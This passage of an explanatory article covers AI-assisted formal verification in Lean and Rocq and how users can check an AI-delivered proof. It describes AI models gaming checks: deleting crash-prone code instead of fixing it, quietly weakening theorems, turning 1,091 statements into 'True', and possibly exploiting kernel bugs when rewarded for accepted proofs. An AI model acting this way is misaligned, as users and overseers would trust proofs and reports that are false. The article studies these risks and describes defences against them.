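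The existing proof helped the model a great deal, as did a user who could tell when it had misunderstood the problem. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an undated Galois post about an earlier stage of this work, similarly found that Claude could complete many difficult steps but needed an expert as "project manager".

Paraskevopoulou later had models extend the proof to a richer source language and show that a program that runs forever still does so after the compilation step. This also worked, "but not without frustration and limitations". Over one weekend, a model turned about 45 handwritten pages on the type safety of a language for smart contracts into 4,400 lines of Rocq, and found a small, fixable error in the original.

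The table compares some of the projects that she describes with two famous proofs that people wrote by hand.

| Proof | Written by | Lines of proof | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert, a C compiler (2005) | people | 42,000 | about 3 person-years |
| seL4, the core of an operating system (2009) | people | 200,000 | about 20 person-years |
| the CertiRocq step (2026) | Claude, with an expert | 7,800 | about 4 days |
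| type safety of the smart-contract language (2026) | a model, with an expert | 4,400 | a weekend |
| theory behind a safety check in the language Move | AI assistants, with an expert | 39,000 | under a month |

The times are not strictly comparable, because the first two include designing software that nobody had verified before and the last three are in calendar days. But the gap is too large for these differences to fully explain. The company Theorem reports a similar ratio for a more routine job, translating all 1,276 statements of a Rocq textbook into Lean with verification. This took about two person-days, compared with an estimated 2.75 person-years by hand.

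### Proofs about the compiled code of 123 libraries

Theorem also worked with Anthropic on the largest project so far, which they published on 22 October 2026. It avoids the problem of writing specifications by reusing existing tests. Many open-source libraries take part in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds them random data to provoke crashes. Each library has one or more fuzz harnesses, short programs that pass the random data to its functions.

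Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe how the method turns a harness into a theorem:

1. A compiler combines the library and the harness into a single program for RISC-V, a family of processors with a simple, openly published design. It adds checks that make the program crash on an invalid memory access, which might otherwise go unnoticed.
2. Software generates the specification automatically from the compiled program and a formal description of RISC-V and Linux. It states that for every input smaller than 64 MB, the program ends normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion.
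3. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checks it.
4. If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library. The software then generates a new specification for the patched program, and Claude proves that one.

In step 4, a model could cheat by removing any code that might crash instead of fixing it. The researchers therefore penalised patches, gave credit for proving which inputs a patch affected, and logged every patch for auditing.

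Claude completed proofs for 239 harnesses from 123 libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) puts the time at a few weeks. The proofs come to about 180 million lines of Rocq, as Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, reports. A typical program has about 18,000 machine instructions and a proof of about 600,000 lines, or roughly 33 lines per instruction. (A blog post by Keles, discussed below, gives the total as a billion lines and cites the same study.)

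The work uncovered hundreds of bugs that years of random testing had missed. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Some appeared only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which random testing rarely tries. The Russian technology site OpenNET, in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), describes two results that go beyond showing that code doesn't crash. Claude proved that the zlib code in the Linux kernel follows the published zlib standard. It also produced a Rust interpreter for part of Python and used Verus to verify it against a formal account of how Python behaves. When researchers compared this interpreter with the standard one on 1.7 million random programs, the results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the remaining differences were known edge cases.

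The theorems cover only single-threaded programs that contain all their code in one file, but many real programs run several threads or load libraries as they start. The theorems also depend on the formal description of the processor and of Linux. Most servers and laptops do not use RISC-V, though work on other processors has begun. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof about a complete Linux program for x86, the most common design in servers, made with frontier models and expert guidance.

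*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how AI agents helped to verify xv6, a small operating system for teaching. Its kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, and the proof has about 1.6 million lines of Rocq, or 240 per line of code, compared with 23 for seL4. The work exposed 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the formal description of RISC-V that the proof relied on.

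### How much of a library a fuzz harness covers

Lim and colleagues object that a fuzz harness makes a poor specification. Developers write a harness to get random data into the library quickly, so it usually calls a few functions in one fixed order, and a proof about the harness covers only that order.

They illustrate this with an invented library that reads data in pieces. Its read function should never return more than the data that remains, but it mistakenly compares each request with the total size. Suppose the data is 64 bytes long and a program asks for 40 bytes twice. The second read starts at byte 40 and continues to byte 80, which is 16 bytes past the end. The fuzz harness opens the data, reads once and closes it. On a first read, the remaining size equals the total size, so the theorem that the harness never crashes is true despite the bug.

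To find out how common such gaps might be, Lim and colleagues examined 29 of the libraries whose proofs are public. On average, a harness called 22.1% of the functions its library offers to other programs. The figure was 58% for zlib and 6.5% for cJSON, a popular library for reading data files. These percentages are based only on which functions the harness names, so they don't measure how much of the library's internal code the proof covers. The sample may also be atypical, because Anthropic published proofs only for programs that needed no changes.

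Lim and colleagues propose a different kind of harness, which treats its input as a list of instructions. One byte might mean "open", another "read" and another "close", and the harness skips any instruction that the library's rules forbid, such as reading before opening. A proof that this harness never crashes would cover every program that follows the rules, however many calls it makes. AI agents wrote such harnesses for all 29 libraries, and the harnesses call 89.3% of the functions on average.

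Nobody has yet proved the theorems these harnesses define. The existing proofs can follow one short sequence of calls from beginning to end, but a proof about sequences of any length needs an invariant, as the loop in the Dafny example did. The invariant for the invented library is that the reading position never passes the end of the data. A real library's invariant would have to describe everything the library keeps in memory between calls. The researchers have released the harnesses as a challenge, and report that ordinary random testing with them has already found new bugs.

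### Whether cheap proofs will make verification ordinary

In December 2025, Kleppmann, a computer scientist, predicted that AI would bring formal verification into the mainstream. For seL4, each line of code needed 23 lines of proof and half a day of expert work, and he guesses that only a few hundred people in the world could do such work. He argues that for most software, bugs cost less than the proofs that would prevent them, especially as users bear much of the cost of bugs. AI makes proofs cheaper, and it also increases the need for them by producing more code than people can review. Kleppmann would prefer AI-written code with a proof to handwritten code without one. He expects writing the specification to become the hard part, though it is still far quicker than writing a proof by hand.

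De Moura, writing a few months later, goes further and argues that verification will speed up development, because companies now spend months or years testing and certifying products such as medical devices and computer chips. He wants to rebuild the basic layers of software with proofs, beginning with cryptography, core libraries, databases and compilers. He also claims that the barrier "is no longer AI capability" but the quality of the proof assistant. As Lean's creator, he has an interest in that conclusion, and Paraskevopoulou's experience counts against it, since the models she used still got stuck on the reasoning itself.

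Later evidence supports the claim that proofs now take less work. The blockchain developer Category reports in *finding bugs that frontier models miss* that one of its Rocq proofs took four person-weeks by hand in July 2025, and guesses that agents could now do over 95% of it. However, Lim and colleagues list the computing cost of generating proofs among the things that still have to come down. Paraskevopoulou finds it disconcerting that her field now depends on commercial models whose price and availability can change without notice.

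Maintenance may take more work, because software changes constantly. The notes *formal verification goes mainstream 2026* point out that a small edit to a program can break its proof and force a lot of rework. An AI system can do that rework, and in the 123-library study Claude had to produce new proofs whenever it patched a bug. It is unclear whether this stays practical for a program that changes every day.

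AI-written proofs may also be awkward for people to maintain. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, measured the proof terms in 96 of OpenAI's Lean projects and compared them with mathlib, the main library of human-written mathematics in Lean. Intermediate claims normally keep a proof short, but 40% of the proofs in OpenAI's projects would have been shorter without them, compared with 13% in mathlib. Reusing repeated parts also shortens proofs, but the AI-written proofs achieved only 31% of the shortening possible this way, compared with 73% in mathlib. These are proofs about mathematics, so proofs about software may differ. If only AI systems ever repair the proofs, their length matters less, though longer proofs still take more work to check.

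Coverage remains the most serious objection. Tolmach and Klaus discuss a case in which Boris Cherny, who leads the coding tool Claude Code at Anthropic, had a model formalise one of the company's software kits in Lean. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus welcome the result but note that finding bugs this way doesn't show that the rest of the code is correct.

Hansen (2026) argues in *To save software engineering from LLMs, we need a mainstream verifiable language* that even if AI could write every proof, it would make little difference unless ordinary engineers knew that verified code was possible and asked for it. They would also need tools that work everywhere their code runs, from web browsers to small embedded devices. Kleppmann makes a milder version of this point, predicting that culture will soon be the main obstacle.

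Interest in formal verification has grown. Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, cites a large rise in web searches for it over two years and attributes the rise mainly to AI coding. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, says that verification has already gone mainstream, citing new companies and the leaders of major coding tools who now talk about it. This evidence doesn't show how much of the software in daily use has a proof. Keles is optimistic about the technology, but says that hearing a system is "formally verified" still doesn't give him much confidence in it, because people use the phrase for many different things.

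## Checking a proof that an AI has delivered

When an AI delivers a proof, the user has only some files and a claim that Lean accepts them. In a November 2026 post on the Xena blog, Kevin Buzzard lists four questions to ask about such files, especially if an AI wrote them. An earlier section covered the first, whether the formal statement matches the intended one. The others are whether the code compiles, whether it proves the theorem as stated, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean's kernel.

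How strictly a proof needs to be checked depends on where it came from. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* calls a proof honest if its author tried to write a valid one, even if they made mistakes. It calls a proof malicious if it contains code designed to mislead the user, and it puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in this group. The manual recommends the following checks, in order of strictness.

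| Check | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| compile the files | errors and missing steps in the theorem itself | missing steps in the lemmas it uses |
| list the axioms | missing steps anywhere, added axioms, reliance on compiled code | theorems added without a check by the kernel |
| replay the compiled files through the kernel | theorems added without a check by the kernel | code that changes what the statement means |
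| run comparator, with independent kernels | changed statements and most malicious code | a bug in every kernel used |

### Compiling in a sandbox

Lean's users can write programs that extend Lean itself, for example with new notation or tactics. This is called metaprogramming, and Lean runs these programs while it compiles a file. So anyone who compiles a stranger's proof also runs the stranger's code, which could delete files or tamper with Lean. The safe way to compile such a proof is in a sandbox, an isolated environment from which a program can't reach the rest of the computer.

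Buzzard used a sandbox when Anthropic asked him to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which consisted of 13 million lines of AI-generated Lean. His own computer soon ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. The company gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, where the proof compiled.

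A proof can also stop compiling because Lean has changed. Artificial Wasteland, a website written by instances of an AI model, published *The Footprint Moved* in November 2026. The paper applied Buzzard's questions to 26 Lean files that support claims on the site. Two of the files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean. Only one of the site's 25 sets of instructions for checking the files specified a version. A user should therefore ask which version of Lean the AI used.

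If the files compile without errors or warnings, Lean's kernel has accepted a proof of the theorem. But that proof may rely on anything in the imported files, including unproved claims.

### Unfinished steps and added axioms

Suppose an AI delivers the proof about `totalFast` from the previous section in this form:

```lean
theorem general (xs : List Nat) :
    ∀ acc, totalFast xs acc = acc + total xs := by
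  sorry

theorem correct (xs : List Nat) : totalFast xs 0 = total xs := by
  rw [general, Nat.zero_add]

#print axioms correct
```

The keyword `sorry` stands for a missing proof. Lean warns about it in `general` but marks `correct` as proved, because `correct` follows from `general`. If the two theorems were in different files of a large library, a user could easily miss the warning.

The last line prints every axiom that `correct` depends on, directly or through other theorems. Lean treats `sorry` as an axiom named `sorryAx`, so that name appears in the output if the proof uses `sorry`. For a finished proof, the output should list nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms, `propext`, `Quot.sound` and `Classical.choice`. An author may have a good reason to add another axiom, such as a published theorem that would take too long to formalise, but the result then depends on that assumption.

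When a calculation is too slow for the kernel, a proof can use Lean's `native_decide` tactic, which compiles the calculation, runs it and adds an axiom stating the result. The kernel accepts this axiom without proof, so the compiler and the library's compiled functions become part of the trusted base, which is everything that has to work correctly for the claim to hold. Independent kernels can't check the calculation either, because they have no access to Lean's compiler.

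The security company Trail of Bits demonstrated the danger with a false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits on one screen. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* explains that the company's researchers were trying out a method of code review with GPT-5.6 when they found a fault in a library function that extracts part of a text. In an extreme case, the compiled function gave a different result from its logical definition. If one expression has two different values, "false" can be proved, and so can every other proposition.

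Lean's editor displayed the blue check marks that normally indicate a proved theorem, although the kernel had no bug. The problem was visible in the list of axioms, which contained a fourth entry, for native evaluation. Lean's developers merged a fix for the more serious part of the fault about three hours after the report and fixed the rest within five days.

The axioms a proof uses can change even if nobody edits the proof. Artificial Wasteland gives a one-line theorem about even numbers that uses two axioms in Lean 4.35.0 and three in Lean 4.36.0. The proof relies on a routine fact that Lean looks up automatically, and the newer version finds a different proof of that fact, which uses the axiom of choice. The theorem is still true, but the same change affected eight theorems on the website, whose pages had stated that they did not use choice.

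### Comparing the statement

A proof can pass these checks and still prove something other than what the reader sees. *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) gives a two-line example. The first line redefines the plus sign, within that file, to mean multiplication. The second proves "1 + 0 = 0", which is now true because 1 times 0 is 0. The file compiles, the list of axioms looks normal, and replaying the file through the kernel produces no error. Lean even displays the theorem as 1 + 0 = 0. The kernel is working correctly, since the proof is valid for the proposition it was given.

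A tool called comparator guards against this. It works as follows:

1. The user writes the theorem in a separate file, with `sorry` in place of the proof. The theorem `correct` mentions the programs `total` and `totalFast`, so the file must contain them too.
2. Comparator compiles the AI's files in a sandbox and exports the statements and proof terms as plain data.
3. Outside the sandbox, comparator checks that the exported statement matches the user's. In Rute's example, one uses addition and the other multiplication, so they don't match.
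4. It checks that the proof uses only axioms on the user's list.
5. Lean's kernel checks the exported proof term, and a second kernel can check it too.

Step 3 also catches cases where a model has weakened a theorem to make it easier to prove. Step 5 requires the user to turn on the second kernel, which is off in the sample settings on Reservoir, Lean's package index. That kernel is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust independently of Lean's own kernel.

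### Why the proof can be checked again

Comparator relies on the correspondence in steps 2 and 5. Since the proof is a term, it can leave the sandbox as data, without the code that produced it. The kernel can then check the term's type without trusting its author.

A course text, *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, builds a small proof assistant with one more safeguard. The proof session manager keeps a copy of the original goal, and the kernel checks the finished term against that copy, so a faulty search can't substitute an easier theorem. Comparator guards against the same substitution by taking the statement from the user's file.

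Anyone who knows the typing rules can write another checker. The Lean Kernel Arena, a website that tests and compares checkers, lists 36. Two checkers may contain different bugs, and if one accepts a proof that the other rejects, at least one of them is wrong. Dafny and Verus produce no proof term for a second program to check.

If Lean's logic were inconsistent, several kernels could agree and still all be wrong, because they all implement the same rules. *Type Checking in Lean 4* lists the soundness of the logic first among the things users of an independent checker still have to trust. Mathematicians have good reasons to trust it. Benjamin Werner and Mario Carneiro showed that Lean's logic is consistent if and only if a certain extension of standard set theory is. The extension assumes infinitely many "strongly inaccessible cardinals", infinite sizes so large that the standard axioms can't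 prove they exist.

*Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) proves a closer match for statements about natural numbers and sets of natural numbers, including the Collatz conjecture. A statement of this kind is provable in the extended set theory exactly when the corresponding type in Lean is inhabited, that is, when Lean can prove it.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

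In practice, errors are more likely to come from bugs in the kernels than from the logic. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written in Lean with AI assistance. It had no unfinished steps, and both Lean's kernel and a week-old copy of nanoda accepted it. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False`. A consistent logic has no such proof, so the error had to be in the kernel.

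*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) traces the error to nested inductive types. These are data types that contain themselves inside another type, such as a tree in which each node holds a list of smaller trees. The kernel converts them into a simpler form, and the conversion sometimes dropped an argument before the kernel had checked its type. Under the correspondence, a missing type check is an unchecked step of reasoning, and this one made it possible to prove any statement, even a false one.

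Nanoda did make this check, but the old copy had an unrelated bug that left a name unchecked in a different kind of expression. The proof exploited both bugs. Jeremy Chen had already reported nanoda's bug, and it was fixed a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix for Lean, suggested that models had simply become strong enough to find such bugs.

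A third checker, Carneiro's lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean's official kernel because Carneiro had based its handling of inductive types on the kernel and copied the mistake. He is proving in Lean that lean4lean follows the rules of Lean's logic, but in July the proof did not yet cover inductive types.

Lean's developers proposed a fix within an hour of the report. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warned users that comparator would not have caught the false proof and advised them to update nanoda as well as Lean. De Moura likewise concludes that independent checking still works if every checker is up to date.

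Ordinary Lean code could not trigger the bug, because the part of Lean that reads the code would have rejected the bad definition. The false proof used metaprogramming to send the definition directly to the kernel. Some people therefore suggested restricting metaprogramming, but de Moura rejects this because an attacker could still write the compiled files directly or alter the computer's memory. The kernel must reject bad definitions itself.

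### The search for other kernel bugs

A few days before the Collatz bug was found, Patrick Hulin had found another bug in Lean's kernel with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) describes it as a way for a malicious program to make the kernel accept any theorem. The program had to run in the same process as the kernel, so comparator, which checks the exported proof separately, was not affected.

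After the false disproof, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped Lean's developers search the kernel with an AI system specialised in cybersecurity. The search led to six corrections, all included in an August release. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) states how serious each one was:

| Effect of the mistake | Number |
|---|---|
| could prove anything, even if comparator checked the proof with Lean's kernel | 1 |
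| could prove anything, but not through comparator | 2 |
| possibly the same, but not through comparator | 1 |
| no known way to prove anything false | 2 |

Nanoda caught all six. Only metaprogramming could trigger them, as with the Collatz bug, so a proof written in good faith in ordinary Lean is very unlikely to have relied on one by accident. The developers also added checks to the kernel and made nanoda part of the standard setup on comparator's public website.

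Lean's kernel had few known bugs for a long time partly because nobody had looked as hard before. The mistakes that people and AI systems found in 2026 were already there, so their discovery doesn't show that Lean became less reliable that year.

### Kernels with a proof of their own

More testing would have found more bugs but could not have shown that none were left. Breitner, who works on Lean, wanted a checker with a proof that it never accepts a false statement. He began on 30 July by asking Claude to change nanoda so that it would justify each of its steps in a simple system of set theory (Breitner, *Riemann con leche*, 2026).

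This version worked on a large part of mathlib but was too slow for practical use. The checker had to construct and keep a second proof for everything it did. It also had to repeat type checks that only those second proofs needed, extra work that Breitner called the "certification tax". He stopped justifying each step of each check and instead set out to prove once that the checker is correct.

The result was con-leche, a kernel written in Lean. According to de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, Claude both wrote the kernel and proved it consistent, under Breitner's close supervision. The proof establishes that any collection of definitions and theorems con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. In outline, a model works like this:

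1. Each type stands for a set, and each term stands for a member of the set for its type.
2. The type `False` stands for the empty set.
3. The empty set has no members, so no term can have type `False`.

This rules out a class of errors, including missing type checks like the one behind the Collatz bug. The verified kernel also executes about 30% fewer instructions than the official one when checking mathlib, and finishes in about 100 seconds on eight processor threads.

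Con-leche's proof assumes that the set theory used for the model is consistent, because Lean can't prove its own logic consistent without a further assumption. Lean's official kernel checked the proof, so a kernel bug could in principle have let a mistake through. But con-leche would be unsound only if its proof relied on such a bug, and users can reduce this risk by checking the proof with another kernel.

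The proof also covers only con-leche's source code, which Lean's compiler must translate before it can run. To guard against a compiler bug, Breitner had AI translate the kernel into Rust. He then used Aeneas, which translates Rust programs into Lean, to prove that the Rust version, called con-ron, follows con-leche's checking algorithm. Lean's compiler and Rust's are unlikely to share a bug, so checking a proof with both kernels protects well against compiler bugs.

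Since version 4.35.0, released in October 2026, Lean has included the kernels con-leche and con-ron, along with nanoda and lean4lean. The command `lake check --paranoid` exports a project and checks it with these four, with the official kernel, and with a version of the official kernel that stops if its memory becomes corrupted. When Artificial Wasteland ran this command on its 26 files, all six checkers accepted every file. But the six are not fully independent. Two are versions of the official kernel, con-ron is a translation of con-leche, and lean4lean follows the official kernel so closely that it shared the Collatz bug.

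In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Breitner says that people who wanted to check the proof soon turned to con-leche.

Not every mathematician is satisfied with such a check. Benjamin Friedman writes in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that he believes results verified in Lean but regards this as essentially an appeal to authority. He says he doesn't know a theorem is true until he has studied the proof and convinced himself. This objection matters less for software, because people who use a verified compression library want it to work and seldom need to understand why it does. Human study can miss errors too. Of the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October, three have since been withdrawn over a sign error,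 and none of those three came with Lean code.

### Whether stored proof terms are worth their cost

Lawrence Paulson saw the false Collatz disproof as evidence against storing proofs at all. Isabelle and the related HOL systems don't need to store proofs, because they protect their theorems in another way. *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) compares stored proof terms to a spare car that someone tows everywhere on a trailer, only to find that it doesn't work either when the first car breaks down. Paulson knew of no case where an independent checker had found an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel.

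De Moura replied, in effect, two days later. Getting a false proof past both checkers took two separate bugs, and the newer version of nanoda lacked the second. Nanoda also caught the six mistakes from the AI search, which weakens Paulson's point about the lack of examples. But people found those mistakes by looking for them, so there is still no known case of a second kernel stopping a false proof that someone was trying to pass off as valid.

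Paulson's other argument concerns the size of the kernel. Isabelle starts from a few basic axioms and constructs data types and recursive functions from them outside the kernel. This is hard work for the developers, but a mistake in it can't make the logic inconsistent. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for inductive types, and the Collatz bug was in that part of the kernel. Paulson thinks that only systems with proof terms seem to need so much in the kernel, and that storing proofs for extra safety has therefore made these systems less safe.

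Breitner's first experiment produced a separate tool, lean-inductive-models, which can construct any inductive type in Lean from five basic ones and produce ordinary Lean proofs that the constructed types behave as they should. This suggests that a future kernel could leave most of the work on inductive types to code that nobody has to trust, as Isabelle does, and still check stored proof terms. Lean's developers are already working on simpler kernels.

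The complaint about weight is harder to answer. Mathlib has 2.5 million lines, Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has more than 13 million, and one recent project has more than 50 million. De Moura concedes that the current way of running independent kernels doesn't scale to projects of this size. Lean's developers want a more compact export format and checkers that recheck only what has changed.

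Paulson's comparison leaves out an advantage of separate checking for proofs written by an AI. In a system that doesn't store proof terms, rechecking a proof normally means rerunning the proof script, which is code from an author who may not be trustworthy. A separate program can check an exported proof term without running any of the author's code. Someone who cares mainly about a small kernel might still prefer HOL Light or Candle, a version of HOL Light with a proof of correctness. Paulson recommends both.

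### Whether AI agents will exploit a checker

AI developers often train models by rewarding them for proofs that a checker accepts. If a bug lets the checker accept a false proof, the training rewards that proof too. A model can therefore learn to exploit a bug it finds by chance, without any wish to deceive. The false Collatz disproof showed that a person working with AI could produce a proof that two kernels wrongly accepted. Some people concluded that an AI agent given a hard theorem might look for a bug instead of a valid proof.

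Breitner calls this concern theoretical. By December 2026 he had not seen any AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being explicitly asked to, only "publicity stunts" in which someone made an agent look sneaky. His observation carries weight because he works on Lean's kernels and follows reports of their bugs. But it covers only attempts that someone noticed, and a successful one might go unnoticed for some time.

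Models also get around tasks in milder ways. As the previous section mentioned, they sometimes weaken a theorem without saying so. Rute also cites a 2025 case involving the Chinese AI company DeepSeek as a "very subtle example" of how Lean can be tricked. These cases show that a user can't assume an accepted proof is safe just because nobody intended to cheat, though they don't show that a model will search for a bug in a kernel.

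Exploiting the known kernel bugs took metaprogramming that an ordinary proof about a sorting function would not need. This is somewhat reassuring, because a reviewer or another AI system could look for such code. The search becomes harder when the proof has millions of lines and includes legitimate metaprograms.

Users can decide what to do without settling the dispute. For a small project, running comparator with two up-to-date kernels takes little effort and protects against honest mistakes as well as deliberate exploits. The choice is more difficult for the largest AI-written proofs, which are the hardest for people to review and take the most computation to check with several kernels.

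## From the checked proof to the running program

Several kernels may agree that a proof is valid, but they have only checked a term, and a processor can't run terms. A Lean program reaches the processor in four steps:

1. Lean's compiler erases the proofs and translates the rest into the language C.
2. A C compiler such as Clang turns the C code into machine code.
3. A linker combines the machine code with Lean's runtime, which manages memory and reads files, and with any other libraries the program uses.
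4. The operating system loads the program, and the processor runs it.

The kernel checks none of these steps, so *Type Checking in Lean 4* lists separately what users have to trust for a proof and for a compiled program. The list for compiled programs adds Lean's compiler, the C compiler and any code that replaces a Lean definition at run time.

### Erased proofs and replaced functions

The function `larger` from an earlier section returns a number with proofs that it is the larger of two inputs. Its compiled version makes one comparison and returns only the number. The executable file contains no trace of the proofs, so a customer who receives only that file can't check them. The customer needs the source code too, and has to compile it or trust someone who did.

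The compiled program may also run a different function from the one in the proof. Lean's definition of the natural numbers suits induction but makes arithmetic slow. Jam (2021), in *Bypass lean functions with lean functions at runtime*, gives addition as an example. Its definition carries the mark `extern`, so compiled programs call a fast external routine instead. The mark `implemented_by` substitutes another Lean function in the same way, and Lean's documentation notes that it does not affect the kernel's checks. Lean doesn't ask for a proof that the two functions agree:

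```lean
def wrongTotal (_ : List Nat) : Nat := 0

@[implemented_by wrongTotal]
def total : List Nat → Nat
  | [] => 0
  | x :: xs => x + total xs

example : total [1, 1] = 2 := rfl
#eval total [1, 1]   -- prints 0
```

The kernel correctly accepts the proof that the total is 2, but the compiled program returns 0. The list of axioms doesn't reveal the problem, because the proof never uses `wrongTotal`. An AI system might add a replacement like this simply to make a program faster. Anyone who plans to run the program should search its source for `implemented_by` and `extern`. The `csimp` mark is safer because it requires a proof that the two functions are equal.

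Code in other languages can also corrupt a Lean program's memory. According to Lean's *Foreign Function Interface*, an external function must normally release each object it receives, or pass it on, exactly once. If it releases an object twice, the runtime may reuse memory that the program still needs. Proofs about the Lean code can't rule this out, since they don't cover memory.

### Extraction from Rocq

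Rocq's users usually get a running program by extraction, which erases the proofs and translates the rest into a language such as OCaml or Haskell. The *Extract* chapter of the textbook Software Foundations does this with an insertion sort. A literal translation is slow, because the number 5 becomes a chain of six data constructors, one for 0 and five that each add 1. Users can tell Rocq to use OCaml's own integers instead, but these have a largest value, and adding 1 to it gives a negative number. A proof in Rocq can rely on n + 1 always being greater than n, so a theorem proved this way may not hold for the extracted program.

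Even without such substitutions, users have to trust the extraction software. Forster, Sozeau and Tabareau (2024), in *Verified Extraction from Coq to OCaml*, wrote a replacement in Rocq and proved it correct. OCaml has no formal definition, so their theorem is about Malfunction, a precisely defined form of an intermediate language inside the OCaml compiler. Rocq (2026) lists the replacement as a package released in March. Users still have to trust the Malfunction and OCaml compilers, and according to MetaRocq's notes on the project, one step for infinite data has no proof yet.

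The guarantee also depends on what the extracted program exchanges with unverified code. Forster and colleagues proved that programs that exchange only plain data, such as numbers and lists, give correct results. If unverified code passes a function to the extracted program, even a simple combination of the two can produce wrong answers or crash. For example, a Rocq function always gives the same output for the same input, so a proof can rule out the case where two identical calls disagree, and the extracted program then has no working code for that case. An OCaml function can cause it by changing a stored value between calls.

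Other projects deal with the code on either side of extraction. Mullen, Pernsteiner and colleagues (2018) built Œuf, a verified compiler for Rocq functions that comes with a formal specification of how C code may call them, so programmers can prove facts about the calling code too. The Peregrine Project translates Agda, Lean and Rocq into one intermediate language and from there into C, Rust, OCaml and other languages. The middle part has been proved correct, as have some of the translations into and out of it. De Moura wrote in October 2026 that his team wants to verify parts of Lean's own compiler.

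### Verified compilers

CompCert, the verified C compiler mentioned earlier, can remove most of the C compiler from the trusted base. Its theorem has this form:

> If compiling program p succeeds and gives assembly code a, then every observable behaviour of a is one that p allows.

The theorem covers only programs without undefined behaviour, such as reading past the end of an array, because the C standard allows a program to do anything once that happens. It also applies only if compilation succeeds, so a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy it.

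*Simple, Light, Yet Formally Verified, Global Common Subexpression Elimination* (2021) lists what CompCert's users still have to trust, including Rocq's logic, extraction, OCaml, the formal definition of C, the front end that prepares ordinary C code for the verified part, and a late step that expands some instructions. Code compiled by CompCert must also pass data between functions in the same way as code from other compilers. Engineers can reduce how much they have to trust by staying within the verified part. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) describes a control system for nuclear plants that strictly avoids CompCert's unproved extensions.

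A component can be kept out of the trusted base without a proof of its own if its output is checked. CompCert's register allocator, which decides where the processor keeps each value, is unverified, but a verified checker examines its output every time. Lean's kernel similarly checks the proofs that tactics produce, so users don't have to trust the tactics.

According to Kanabar (2023), CompCert and CakeML, which compiles a language similar to ML, were then the only two general-purpose compilers verified end to end. AI has since made such work faster. *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how one expert directed AI agents that moved CompCert's verified core to Lean in about six weeks. An early audit found that 1,091 theorem statements had become just `True`, even though the code compiled. The agents repaired them before rebuilding most of the proofs.

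The new version of the verified C compiler replaces Rocq's kernel, extraction and OCaml in the trusted base with Lean's kernel, compiler and runtime. Its users also have to trust an unverified C compiler, which translates the output of Lean's compiler.

| What users have to trust | What can reduce that trust |
|---|---|
| replacement functions match their definitions | a `csimp` proof |
| the translation out of the proof assistant | verified extraction |
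| the C compiler | a verified compiler, or a proof about the machine code |
| code that calls the verified functions | a specified interface, as in Œuf |
| the runtime, operating system and hardware | proofs based on a model of them, which users then have to trust |

*Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* describes a future in which users of AI-written software need to trust only the specification and the proof checker. A verified compiler alone would not be enough for this, because the program would still depend on an operating system, hardware and usually a runtime.

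### Memory, time, input and concurrency

In Lean's logic, two functions are equal if they give the same output for every input. The theorem from an earlier section therefore makes `totalFast xs 0` interchangeable with `total xs`. On a computer they can behave differently. `total` has to store each number on the stack, the memory reserved for unfinished function calls, until it reaches the end of the list. A list of millions of numbers could exhaust the stack and crash the program, even though the theorem about its result is true.

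The theorem doesn't cover running time, for the same reason. The first version of CompCert4Lean was too slow on some programs to complete its tests. One cause was an unnecessary copy of an entire array. The agents replaced the code responsible and proved the replacement equal to the original. An AI agent later changed the compiler so that its compiled programs ran in 11.7% less time than those from the original CompCert, and the correctness theorem stayed the same throughout.

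A pure function can't read a file or a network connection, so an outer layer of code does that and passes the data on. Proving anything about the outer layer requires a model of what the operating system may do, including returning only half of the requested data or failing in the middle of a write. The proof doesn't cover any behavior that the model leaves out.

Concurrency can break a program even if each part is correct on its own. Suppose two threads each add 10 to an account that holds 100. Both read 100, both compute 110 and both store 110, so one payment is lost. A proof that the addition is correct doesn't rule this out, because the theorem has to cover every order in which the threads' steps might occur.

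### The fuzzing of lean-zip

In April 2026, Kiran Gopinathan tested how much these gaps matter. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how he gave Claude a copy of lean-zip, the AI-written compression library whose main theorem covers round trips. He first removed the theorems, the documentation and the links to the original C library, so that Claude would not find out the code was verified and therefore give up early.

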